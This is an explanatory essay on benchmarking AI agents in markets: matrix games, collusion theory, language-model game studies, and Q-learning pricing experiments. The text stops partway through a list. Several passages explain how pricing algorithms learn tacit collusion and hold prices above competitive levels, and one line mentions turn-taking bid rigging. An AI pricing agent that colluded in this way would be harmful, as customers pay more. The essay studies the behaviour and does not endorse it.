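# Testing AI agents in competitive markets: the limits of matrix games and the requirements of a realistic benchmark

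## The basic ideas of matrix games, markets and benchmarks

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending a message, placing an order or changing a price, with little human direction at each step. Firms have begun to let such agents act for them in markets, where the result of a decision depends partly on what competitors do. Researchers study how agents behave in such markets by entering them in artificial competitions. The simplest are matrix games, in which a few players choose from a short list of moves and a fixed table gives each player's payoff. More elaborate competitions simulate a whole market, with customers, stock and rival firms. Some of these serve as benchmarks, which are standard tests whose scores can be used to compare agents.

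Social scientists have used matrix games for decades to study when people cooperate, and economists use closely related games to model competition among a few sellers. Researchers studying pricing software adopted these models. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) notes that much of the debate over whether such software raises prices relies on simulations with fixed sellers and a specified demand function.

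### AI agents and the decisions firms give them

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that definitions of an AI agent vary but all include autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes today's agents as large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with memory and tools. Tools are functions that the model can call to read or change something outside itself, and they determine the agent's action space, the set of things it can do. For example, a language model can recommend a share purchase without any tools, but it needs access to a brokerage account to make the trade.

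In pricing research, "agent" often means something much simpler, a learning algorithm that cannot use language. It posts a price, observes the profit, and adjusts how likely it is to choose that price again. Q-learning, the most common algorithm in this literature, keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price. Both kinds of agent have a policy, which is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. They arrive at that policy so differently that a finding about one may not hold for the other.

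Some firms already use software to set prices. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that retailers are starting to use AI to decide what to order, manage inventory and negotiate with suppliers. Pactum, which makes a negotiating agent, claims on its website that Walmart has used the agent to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Consumers can use agents too. Amazon's shopping assistant can buy a product automatically once it reaches a price the customer has set, according to Anadolu Agency's *How leading retailers worldwide are putting AI to work*. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents on different sides of a deal to trade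 directly with one another, too fast for people to supervise.

It is hard to tell how much of this activity runs without a human checking it, and several of the claims come from companies selling the software. Stein measures agent activity more broadly, using downloads of publicly available agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, software development accounted for 90% of downloads, and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool.

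### Environments and benchmarks

An environment is the simulated world that receives an agent's actions and returns their results. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent sets a price of $3 and the environment returns forty sales. A benchmark adds a task, a scoring method and a test protocol (how many runs, how long, against whom) to determine whether forty sales is a good result.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a benchmark's score. Task validity requires that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity requires that a passing grade reflects real success. The paper's example of a failure is τ-bench, a customer service test that includes airline bookings. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable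 ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

A market benchmark is a simulated market with fixed rules, a scoring method and a test protocol, used to compare agents. Unlike most other benchmarks, it has no answer key. A benchmark can check whether an agent changed an airline ticket correctly, but the profit from a price of $3 depends on the rival population, the set of other agents in the market. Chance also affects profit, so designers often fix the seed, the number that determines a simulation's random events, to let two agents face the same sequence of customers.

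### Matrix games and Nash equilibrium

A matrix game has a fixed set of players, a fixed list of actions for each player, and a fixed table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. They may play once or many times, as long as the table stays the same. Textbooks call a single round a normal-form game and write the table as a payoff function for each player.

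The standard prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A strategy is a complete plan of play, which in a single round may be just one action. The definition requires only stability, so a game can have several equilibria, and all the players may be worse off in one of them than in some other outcome that none of them can reach alone.

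### Competing in prices or in quantities

Bertrand competition, which dates from 1883, is one of economists' two classic models of competition among a few firms. The firms choose prices simultaneously and buyers respond. Each firm's profit is the quantity it sells times the gap between its price and its unit cost. If the products are identical, the firms have the same unit cost and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, the equilibrium price equals that cost, because at any higher price a firm could take the whole market by charging slightly less. If the products differ, some buyers will pay a little more for the one they prefer, so the equilibrium price is above unit cost.

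Cournot competition is the older model, from 1838. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. The model suits industries in which firms must commit to output before they know the price.

Either model needs a demand function, the rule that says how much buyers purchase at each set of prices. A common choice in research on pricing algorithms is logit demand, which splits buyers among the offers, and the option of not buying, in proportion to the exponential of each option's appeal. Bichler and colleagues give the share of firm *i* in a form equivalent to this:

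$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left((a_i - p_i)/\mu\right)}{\exp(a_0/\mu) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left((a_j - p_j)/\mu\right)}$$

Here *a* is a product's quality, *p* is its price, and *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The number μ measures how different the products seem to consumers. For example, two firms each sell a product of quality 2, with *a*₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. If both charge $1.50, each gets 47% of consumers and the other 6% buy nothing. If one firm cuts its price to $1.40, it gets 57% and its rival gets 38%. If μ is 0.05 instead, consumers see the products as nearly interchangeable, and the firm that makes the same ten-cent cut gets 88%.

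### Two sellers and two prices

A simpler, linear demand function makes it possible to work an example by hand. Two shops sell rival brands of bottled juice, and each bottle costs them $1. The daily sales of either shop are

$$q = 100 - 40 \times \text{own price} + 20 \times \text{rival's price}$$

A shop that raises its price by ten cents loses four sales a day. The rival gains two of those sales, and neither shop makes the other two.

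Each shop wants the price that maximises (price − 1) × *q*. Calculus gives its best reply to any rival price: $1.75 plus a quarter of what the rival charges. Against a rival at $3, the best reply is $2.50. The rival's best reply to $2.50 is about $2.38, and further replies move both prices towards the Nash equilibrium of $2.33, where each price is the best reply to the other. At those prices, each shop sells 53.3 bottles and earns $71.10 a day.

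A single owner of both shops would charge more. At equal prices, each shop sells 100 − 20 × price bottles, and the combined profit peaks at $3, where each shop sells 40 bottles and earns $80. Cournot competition, in which the shops choose quantities and prices adjust, falls between the two results. Each shop would bring 48 bottles to market, sell them at $2.60 and earn $76.80.

If each shop can charge only $2.33 or $3, the whole market fits in a table of four cells. Each cell lists shop A's daily profit and then shop B's, in dollars.

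| | B charges $2.33 | B charges $3 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2.33 | 71.1, 71.1 | 88.9, 53.3 |
| A charges $3 | 53.3, 88.9 | 80, 80 |

A earns more at the low price whatever B charges. It earns 71.1 instead of 53.3 if B's price is low, and 88.9 instead of 80 if B's price is high. The same is true for B, so both charge $2.33, although both would earn more if they both charged $3.

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it satisfies the inequalities that *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets out for such games. Mutual cooperation (80) pays each player more than mutual defection (71.1) or being exploited (53.3). Two cooperators together earn 160, more than the 142.2 that an exploiter and its victim earn. Each player has reason to defect out of greed, because defecting against a cooperator earns 88.9 rather than 80, and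 out of fear, because defecting against a defector earns 71.1 rather than 53.3. The word "cooperation" can mislead in a market, however, because when the shops cooperate, their customers pay 67 cents more a bottle and buy 80 bottles a day instead of 107.

### Playing the same table every day

In a repeated game, the players play the same matrix game, called the stage game, over and over. Each shop can now base its price on what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose each shop charges $3 until either undercuts the other, and $2.33 in every round after that.

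Whether the high price survives depends on how much the shops care about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, the weight a firm gives to a dollar of profit tomorrow relative to a dollar today. It reflects interest, and it can also reflect the chance that the market closes overnight. Staying at $3 is worthwhile if

$$\frac{80}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 88.9 + \frac{71.1\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

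The left side is the value of earning 80 every day, and the right side is the value of earning 88.9 on one day and 71.1 on every later day. *Triggering Inspections*, an article on cartels, gives the same condition with letters for the three profits. Here the solution is δ ≥ 0.5, because undercutting brings in an extra $8.90 once and costs $8.90 on each day that follows. At δ = 0.5, the endless series of later losses is worth exactly as much as the single gain. The threat is also believable, because $2.33 is each shop's best reply to $2.33, so neither gains by calling off the punishment.

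Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay above the competitive equilibrium in this way without any explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) also derives a threshold of one half for two firms, but from a different model, in which the products are identical, a firm that undercuts captures the whole market, and profits then fall to zero. With *n* firms the threshold becomes 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.67 for three. The paper also converts the discount factor into an interest rate. A factor of one half corresponds to 100% interest per period, which would be 100% a day for shops that reset prices daily. Ordinary interest rates are far lower, so impatience alone would hardly ever stop these two shops from colluding.

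They may not do so, however, because charging $2.33 every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. Researchers therefore have to run a particular algorithm to find out what it does.

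It also matters whether the shops know when the game will end. If both know which day is the last, neither has future profits to protect on that day, so both charge $2.33. Because they will do so whatever happens the day before, they also charge $2.33 on that day, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An experiment with an announced final day therefore poses a different problem from one that might end at any time.

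### Games in which the table changes

In a stochastic game, the players' actions change the state, which affects their later options and payoffs. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in the early 1950s, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists pricing and advertising among its applications. A stochastic game is defined by its possible states, the actions open to each player in each state, the payoffs, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the players act. Leibo and colleagues add an observation function, which determines how much of the state each player can see. In their formulation, a matrix game is the special case with a single state that both players can fully see.

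The juice shop example becomes a stochastic game if each shop has only 100 bottles to last two days. If both charge $3, each sells 40 bottles a day and has enough for both days. A shop that undercuts on the first day sells 67 bottles and has 33 left, too few for the 53 customers it would get on the second day if both shops charged $2.33. The second day's payoffs therefore depend on the first day's prices, and a single payoff table cannot describe both days. A learning algorithm that treats yesterday's prices as its "state" can still be playing an ordinary repeated game, because remembering prices changes its behaviour but not the payoffs.

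The matching notion of equilibrium is Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state and no player can gain by deviating, whatever state the game has reached.

### What the payoff table fixes in advance

Whoever writes down the four cells of the juice example has settled a good deal before either shop opens. A larger table could hold fifty prices or five shops, but its author would still have to close the list before play began. Economists accept this because it lets them calculate the equilibrium exactly, which data from real markets seldom allow. The fixed items are these:

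- The products. Each shop sells one juice for ever, and cannot improve it, drop it or add a second.
- The prices on offer. A shop free to choose any price would undercut a $3 rival at $2.50, not $2.33, and earn $90. That alone raises the discount factor needed for collusion from 0.50 to 0.53.
- Demand. The numbers 100, 40 and 20 hold every day, whatever the weather and however the shop treated its customers last week.
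- Costs. A bottle costs $1 whether the shop sells 27 or 67. There is no rent, no spoiled stock and no supplier to bargain with.
- The number of firms. High prices attract no third shop, and neither of the two can go bankrupt. Ivaldi and colleagues explain why this matters: where entry is easy, newcomers eat into profits however the existing firms behave, so the threat of punishment has less force.
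- What each firm knows. Both shops know the entire table, including the rival's costs, and in the repeated version each sees what the other charged. Bichler and colleagues observe that sellers entering a real market usually have limited information about rivals' costs or about demand at different prices, and must learn by trying prices out.
- Timing. The shops move simultaneously, once a day, and can answer an undercut the next morning. If a shop weights each day at 0.9 of the day before, the high price survives a rival that takes six days to respond and collapses if the response takes seven.

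## The argument that matrix games are not enough, and the case for them

A matrix game such as the one between the two juice shops is an easy test to give an AI agent. The argument against relying on it to predict how the agent will trade has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test of market strategy should call for the decisions that a market demands, and it should rank agents in the order a market would.
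2. A matrix game fixes things that a firm must discover or can change, such as demand, its products and the number of rivals.
3. When an experimenter frees those things, agents behave differently and their ranking changes.
4. Results from matrix games alone therefore do not support claims about how agents behave in markets.

The conclusion is modest, because it still allows matrix games to count as evidence alongside other tests.

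The opening premise is stronger than it needs to be. A reading test can predict who will pass a law course without containing any law, and a matrix game might likewise rank agents correctly without resembling a market. If it did, the missing customers and rivals would matter much less. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether agents' behaviour and rankings change between a matrix game and a market, which only experiments can show.

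A matrix game fixes this much by definition, but a game theorist can reply that any finite market simulation can become a single matrix game if each complete plan of play counts as one action. Suppose the juice shops choose between two prices every day for a week. A plan that responds to the rival's past prices has to cover 127 situations, so each shop has 2¹²⁷ possible plans, or about 10³⁸, which is too many to write down in a table. The table would also give each plan one row, no matter how hard the plan is to carry out.

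### Two games with the same payoff table

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind objected that matrix games treat cooperation as a single move, when in practice it is a long course of action that a player has to learn. They studied what they call sequential social dilemmas, which are games played over many steps where private and shared interests conflict as they do in a matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

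In their Gathering game, two players move around a grid collecting apples, which grow back after a delay. Either player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. One wolf can catch it alone, but both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. The agents were small neural networks that learned each game by trial and error.

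Leibo and colleagues then matched cooperative policies against uncooperative ones and entered the average results in a payoff table. Both games could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who began with the table would have used the same model for both. Yet agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that larger networks can learn the harder skill in each game, which is hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

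In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily. This conflicts with the theory of repeated games, in which patience helps to sustain cooperation. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking a rival benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself.

Leibo and colleagues concede that the matrix game would be the better model, because it is simpler, if the longer games led to the same conclusions. Their results show that the conclusions can differ, although neither game is a market. The effect of network size may also mean little for a language model, which can type a lower price without any training. It is more likely to struggle with the rest of the plan, such as ordering enough stock for the customers that the lower price attracts.

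The 2026 versions of the argument are about language models. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) accepts that these models can reason strategically in matrix games, but objects that such games lack the feedback and enforcement of a real marketplace. *Market-Bench* (2026), which simulates a market where firms can go bankrupt, treats matrix-game tests as a separate line of research. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) warns that performance on well-known games may not carry over to the setting where a company uses a model. All three papers present their own test or simulation, which gives the researchers an interest in finding the older tests inadequate.

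### How language models play the classic games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of language models in matrix games. It covers 1,224 games, each with two players, two options per player and ten rounds. The models tested were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed the results so far and asked for the next choice. Each model's score was the points it earned as a share of what it would have earned if both players had always chosen in its favour.

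GPT-4 scored highest overall, at 85%, and Llama 2 scored lowest, at 70%. GPT-4 scored 99% in games where the same outcome is best for both players, 87% in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, and 80% in games where the players gain by matching but prefer different matches.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that the study examined most closely, each player scored 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator scored nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. If the partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. Akata and colleagues describe this behavior as unforgiving and selfish.

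Both juice shops stayed at $3 because each would cooperate until the other defected, and then never again. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in every round, even though the prompt announced the number of rounds and the equilibrium was to defect from the start. An economist could reasonably suspect that two such agents would keep prices high in a market. But the table made cooperation easy, because it contained one cooperative option and any departure from it was obvious. A real shop has to work out which price would suit both sides, and a rival's price cut may only mean that the rival's costs have fallen.

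GPT-4 had more trouble in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. When GPT-4 faced a partner that alternated, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched in only half of the rounds.

These models are now old, and later work suggests that the results depend heavily on the model. Li and Shirado (2025) used six games about cooperation and punishment, including one in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, to compare models that reason at length before answering and models that do not. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce norms, and groups with more reasoning models earned less over repeated rounds. However, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably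 calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human choices in such games.

It is unclear what these results reveal about a model. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Many people refuse low offers, although accepting would earn them more. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies find that language models also refuse low offers, unless the prompt tells them to maximise their own gain. The paper raises the question of what these refusals are evidence of. They could reflect a stable tendency of the model, or the model could be imitating what people do in the many written accounts of the game. A firm that tells its agent to maximise profit is giving it a similar instruction, so refusals observed without one may not predict how that agent will behave.

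### Whether models recognise the games

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model might repeat what it has read rather than work out what to do. Researchers try to prevent this by disguising the game. Akata and colleagues called the options F and J, then repeated the test with other letters, with dollars or coins instead of points, and with different cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving toward the partner that defected once, with joint cooperation at or below 10% in all but two combinations of letters and units.

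Other changes to the prompt had more effect. GPT-4 began to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Akata and colleagues also cite experiments in which different prompts increased or decreased GPT-3's self-interest. The labels therefore seem to matter less than what the prompt implies about the other player or the goal.

This does not rule out recognition, because a model could still recognise a relabelled game from its payoffs. Shadarevian and colleagues tested for something similar in card games by measuring how closely each game resembled two simple forms of poker that researchers often use. If the strongest models were relying on what they had read about poker, their lead should have been largest in the most similar games. It was larger in the less similar ones, and the relationship disappeared after an adjustment for the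 games' complexity. No comparable test seems to exist for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so recognition there remains a plausible worry with little direct evidence.

### Games that are richer than a matrix but are not markets

Several tests of language models add features that matrix games lack, and reviews of the field often cover them alongside market benchmarks. But each test leaves out a large part of what a firm does.

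*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) studies two-player games in which the players can send each other messages. In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and every delay reduces its value to them. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to convince a buyer who does not.

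Theory still provides a benchmark for the bargaining game. If the bargaining can continue indefinitely and both players know each other's discount factors, Alice should propose to keep this share, and Bob should accept at once:

$$\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}$$

With both discount factors at 0.9, Alice keeps 53%. If the players don't agree until the third offer, 81% of the original value remains. The wording of an offer plays no role in the theory, and GLEE makes it possible to vary that wording while keeping the numbers the same.

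The GLEE dataset contains 587,000 decisions by 13 models in more than 80,000 games. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) reports that it covers 1,320 versions of the three games, and turns the results into payoff tables for the choice of model. Shapira and colleagues found that no model was best on any of their measures in every setting, and that a model's results depended strongly on which model it faced. People either beat every model or lost to all of them, depending on the game and their role in it. A ranking from one game would hide much of this variation.

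GENSTRAT uses a program to generate new two-player, zero-sum card games with betting, so that a model cannot have seen them before. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips per game on all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight most complex. Part of that increase came from higher stakes. Adjusted for stakes, the gap on the complex games was 1.35 times the overall gap. The models differed most where the value of a move depended on what would happen later in the deal.

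A matrix game with two options is simpler than anything in GENSTRAT. On the easiest third of the games that Shadarevian and colleagues could score exactly, the strongest models made a best possible move 98% of the time. A test that simple can identify weak models, but it leaves little room to distinguish between strong ones.

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) comes closest to running a business. It adapts a 1985 card game in which four players collect sets of animals. Players buy animals at auction or challenge a rival for one with a hidden offer, which may be a bluff worth nothing. Money is limited and players get no change, so one who pays 60 with a 100 card loses the other 40. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets with a total value of 1,250 beat two with a total value of 1,800.

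Seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs that followed fixed rules played in 242 games. One program, which tracked every card and payment it could observe, ranked above six of the seven models, and another, which pursued complete sets, ranked above five. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly outperformed all three programs. Some models bid more money than they had, which the programs never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once challenged a rival for a goose when it had no money, and lost to an offer of 10 coins.

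Müller and Müller conclude that the models have the separate skills but fail to combine them. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test bidding and bluffing separately, so it cannot show that the models had those skills. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, and the programs received exact data, while the models had to read descriptions. More capable models might avoid these errors.

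| | Matrix game | GLEE | GENSTRAT betting games | Cattle Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Messages between players | No | Optional | No | No |
| Hidden information | No | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Money carried forward | No | No | Within one deal | Through 50 to 60 turns |
| Customers choosing between sellers | Only as fixed payoffs | No | No | No |

### The case for simple games

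Supporters of matrix games can point out that the equilibrium is known, so a researcher can tell a good decision from a lucky one. Profit in a simulated market cannot separate the two as clearly. In GENSTRAT, Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 games, which let them compare models with perfect play. The strongest models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made a best possible move in 99% of the decisions they could score.

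However, equilibrium play is not always the most profitable. One GENSTRAT game has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the other player bets with the king and sometimes bluffs with the jack. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called, losing six chips each time. GPT-6 Astra finished well below average in that game although it ranked first overall. In a market, an agent's profit depends on the rivals it faces, so a test that scores closeness to equilibrium can rank agents differently than their profits would. A repeated matrix game can also have many equilibria, according to the folk theorem, so there may be no single correct answer.

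Small games also take few resources to run, so researchers can repeat them many times and change one thing at a time. Longer games take more resources, and their results are noisier. In Cattle Trade, the best model averaged 6,232 points with a standard deviation of 4,026, so even after about 50 games the standard error is roughly 570 points. One of the other models played only 14 games. The ease of running small games is a good reason to begin with a matrix game, especially to find out why an agent does something. It does not answer the objection that the agent might behave differently in a market, because repeating a game makes the measurement more precise without changing what is measured. Longer simulations can also reduce noise by fixing the seed, as GENSTRAT does when two models play the same deal from both seats.

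Experimental economists faced a similar complaint about their laboratories. Vernon Smith and Charles Plott, two founders of the field, replied that a general theory of markets must also apply to simple ones. If it fails in a laboratory with a few traders, its supporters need to explain why it should work anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells an AI agent as a general negotiator or pricing tool.

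This defence supports conclusions from an agent's failure better than conclusions from its success, because an agent that handles an easy case may still struggle with a harder one. Smith's best-known experiments were simple markets rather than matrix games. Buyers and sellers knew their own values or costs but not other people's, and they found a price by making offers. His example therefore supports using small simulated markets more directly than using payoff tables.

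Failures in simple games seem informative. Llama 3.3 came last both in GENSTRAT's betting games and when the researchers tested ten models in a simulated market. In a negotiation game from the same study, the five weaker models made all but one of the deals in which a player accepted less than it could have got by walking away.

A failure in a matrix game still needs to be explained, because it may be less serious than it looks. GPT-4 failed to take turns, but it coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. A company could easily add that step to an agent, and the original test would then underestimate the agent. Such a failure also would not always be bad for customers. Firms that rig bids sometimes take turns winning contracts, and an agent that cannot alternate would be bad at this.

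### How well game scores predict market scores

No study appears to have ranked the same agents in matrix games and in a market and then compared the two rankings. The closest evidence for matrix games comes from *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023), which gave a model worked examples of how to reason about the other player's values and beliefs, and tested the method on many variations of simple matrix games. The same approach produced human-like strategies in more realistic negotiations without further training. This shows that a prompting method tested on matrix games can also work in negotiations, but not that the best matrix-game player would also be the best negotiator.

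GENSTRAT offers a more direct comparison, although it starts from betting games. Shadarevian and colleagues built a small market in which two firms compete repeatedly, keep their production capacity from round to round, pay to redesign products and do not know when the game will end. Ten models played it, and the rank correlation between their results in this market and in the betting games was 0.78, where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings average 0.

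The published scores give the following ranks among the ten models. The last column is from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer.

| Model | Betting games | Market | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 8 | 6 |
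| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The same five models take the top five places in both the betting games and the market, and this accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the two rankings. The rank correlation is only 0.10 within the top five and 0.10 within the bottom five. If the order within each group were random, the correlation across all ten models would still average 0.76. A buyer can therefore use the betting games to avoid the weaker models, but the games are little help in choosing among the stronger ones.

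LMArena predicts the market ranking about as well, with a correlation of 0.81, even though its voters judge chat answers, so general ability could explain much of the result. The betting games predict strategic play more broadly better than LMArena does. When Shadarevian and colleagues combined the market with five other new games, the betting games had a correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.72 for LMArena.

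Some of the disagreement within the groups is probably noise. The market results rest on 30 pairs of matches, and the models in second, third and fourth place had almost the same score. A firm choosing an agent would usually compare models of similar ability, so a study of matrix games would need to do the same. If it mixed very strong models with very weak ones, almost any test of general ability would appear to predict success in a market.

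## Pricing experiments that add one market feature at a time

Research on pricing algorithms can test the argument more directly than comparing card games with markets. Researchers have taken one standard model of price competition and changed one part at a time, which shows whether a conclusion from the simple version still holds.

The smallest change to the two juice shops is to let them charge any price instead of only $2.33 or $3. Undercutting then becomes slightly more profitable, so the weight on tomorrow needed to keep both shops at $3 rises, but only from 0.50 to 0.53.

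The finer price list matters more when shops are less patient. If both shops weight tomorrow's profit at 0.3, they cannot collude with only two prices, because 0.3 is below the required 0.50. With a free choice of price, they still cannot hold $3, but they can hold $2.70, where each earns $78.20 a day. A shop that undercuts $2.70 earns at most $81.20 once, which is too small a gain to justify earning $71.10 a day from then on. A researcher who used the two-price table would conclude that these shops must compete, when they can keep prices 37 cents above the competitive level.

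### The Q-learning experiment

Many later studies build on the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020). Two sellers face logit demand, and each uses a Q-learning algorithm to set its price. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) repeats the experiment with small changes.

In their version, each algorithm chooses from 20 evenly spaced prices. These run from just below the lowest Nash price in the study to just above the highest price that a single owner of both firms would charge. The algorithm remembers only what the two sellers charged in the previous round, which gives 400 possible situations. For each situation it keeps an estimate of the long-term profit from each price, so everything it knows fits in a table of 8,000 numbers. After every round it updates one of them:

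$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(o,a) + \alpha\left(R + \delta \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\right)$$

Here *o* is the previous pair of prices, *a* is the price the algorithm has just charged, *R* is the profit it earned and *o*′ is the new pair of prices. The learning rate α is 0.15, so the new estimate gives 85% weight to the old estimate and 15% to the sum of *R* and the discounted value of the best price in the next period.

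At first each algorithm picks prices at random. The chance of a random pick falls to about 2% after a million rounds. When an algorithm doesn't pick at random, it charges the price with the highest estimate. Training ends when neither algorithm has changed its preferred price for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

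The average profit after training is π̄, the profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium is πᴺ, and the profit when a single owner sets both prices is πᴹ. The index is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The juice shops at $2.70 would have an index of 0.80, although their price is only 55% of the way from $2.33 to $3, because profit rises steeply just above $2.33 and flattens out near $3. Some later studies report an index of prices instead, which is not interchangeable with the profit index.

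The algorithms learned to charge more than the Nash price without communicating. In the version by Eschenbaum and colleagues, the index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. The price list explains part of this at low costs, because almost every available price is above the Nash price and even random pricing earns more than the Nash profit. At the highest costs, random pricing earns less than the Nash profit, so the price list cannot explain why the index was still 0.70 or more.

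High profits alone do not show that the algorithms are colluding, because the algorithms may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore let the algorithms finish learning and then forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually climbed back. Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same pattern after a forced cut to roughly the Nash price. This resembles the threat that keeps the juice shops at $3, except that the algorithms' retaliatory price cuts are temporary.

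It is less certain that the threat of punishment causes the high prices. The economist Xavier Lambin has argued that Q-learning algorithms with no memory of past prices, and therefore no way to punish rivals, can also end up charging too much.

### Rivals from a different training run

In the original experiment, the two algorithms learn together, and the researchers measure prices while each algorithm still faces the opponent it trained with. A firm would more likely train its software privately and then use it against unfamiliar competitors. Eschenbaum and colleagues imitated this by training pairs from different random starting points, then matching each algorithm with one from another pair. They left demand, costs and the price list unchanged. The index fell to about zero on average and did not recover when the algorithms kept playing.

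In a second test, the new rival also had different costs from the one in training. The index was 72% lower on average than in training, and most of the remaining gains went to the seller with the lower cost.

Each algorithm had overfitted to one partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond to a price cut with quite different sequences of cuts and increases. An algorithm that had learned one sequence could not follow the other.

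A firm could let its algorithm keep learning after launch. When Eschenbaum and colleagues allowed this, profits exceeded the Nash level from the start, and the index eventually returned to a fairly high level. The recovery again took a very large number of rounds, and the original training had taken over two million on average. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, two million rounds would last 38 years.

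High prices survived a change of rival when the algorithms remembered only their own last price, at least at the higher cost levels. Such an algorithm cannot see a rival's price cut, so it cannot punish one after training. Its high prices are closer to a shared habit than to an agreement backed by threats. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate how they design their software, since simpler designs produced the high prices that survived a change of rival.

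### Other pricing software in the same market

Bichler and colleagues say there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common among real sellers, and they tested bandit algorithms instead. A bandit algorithm sets a price and observes its own profit, and it needs no information about rivals or demand.

They entered four of these algorithms in two-seller markets with three kinds of demand and 21 possible prices. Each run lasted 250,000 rounds:

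- Epsilon-greedy usually charges the price with the best average profit so far, and now and then picks one at random.
- Exp3 picks at random but favours prices that have earned more.
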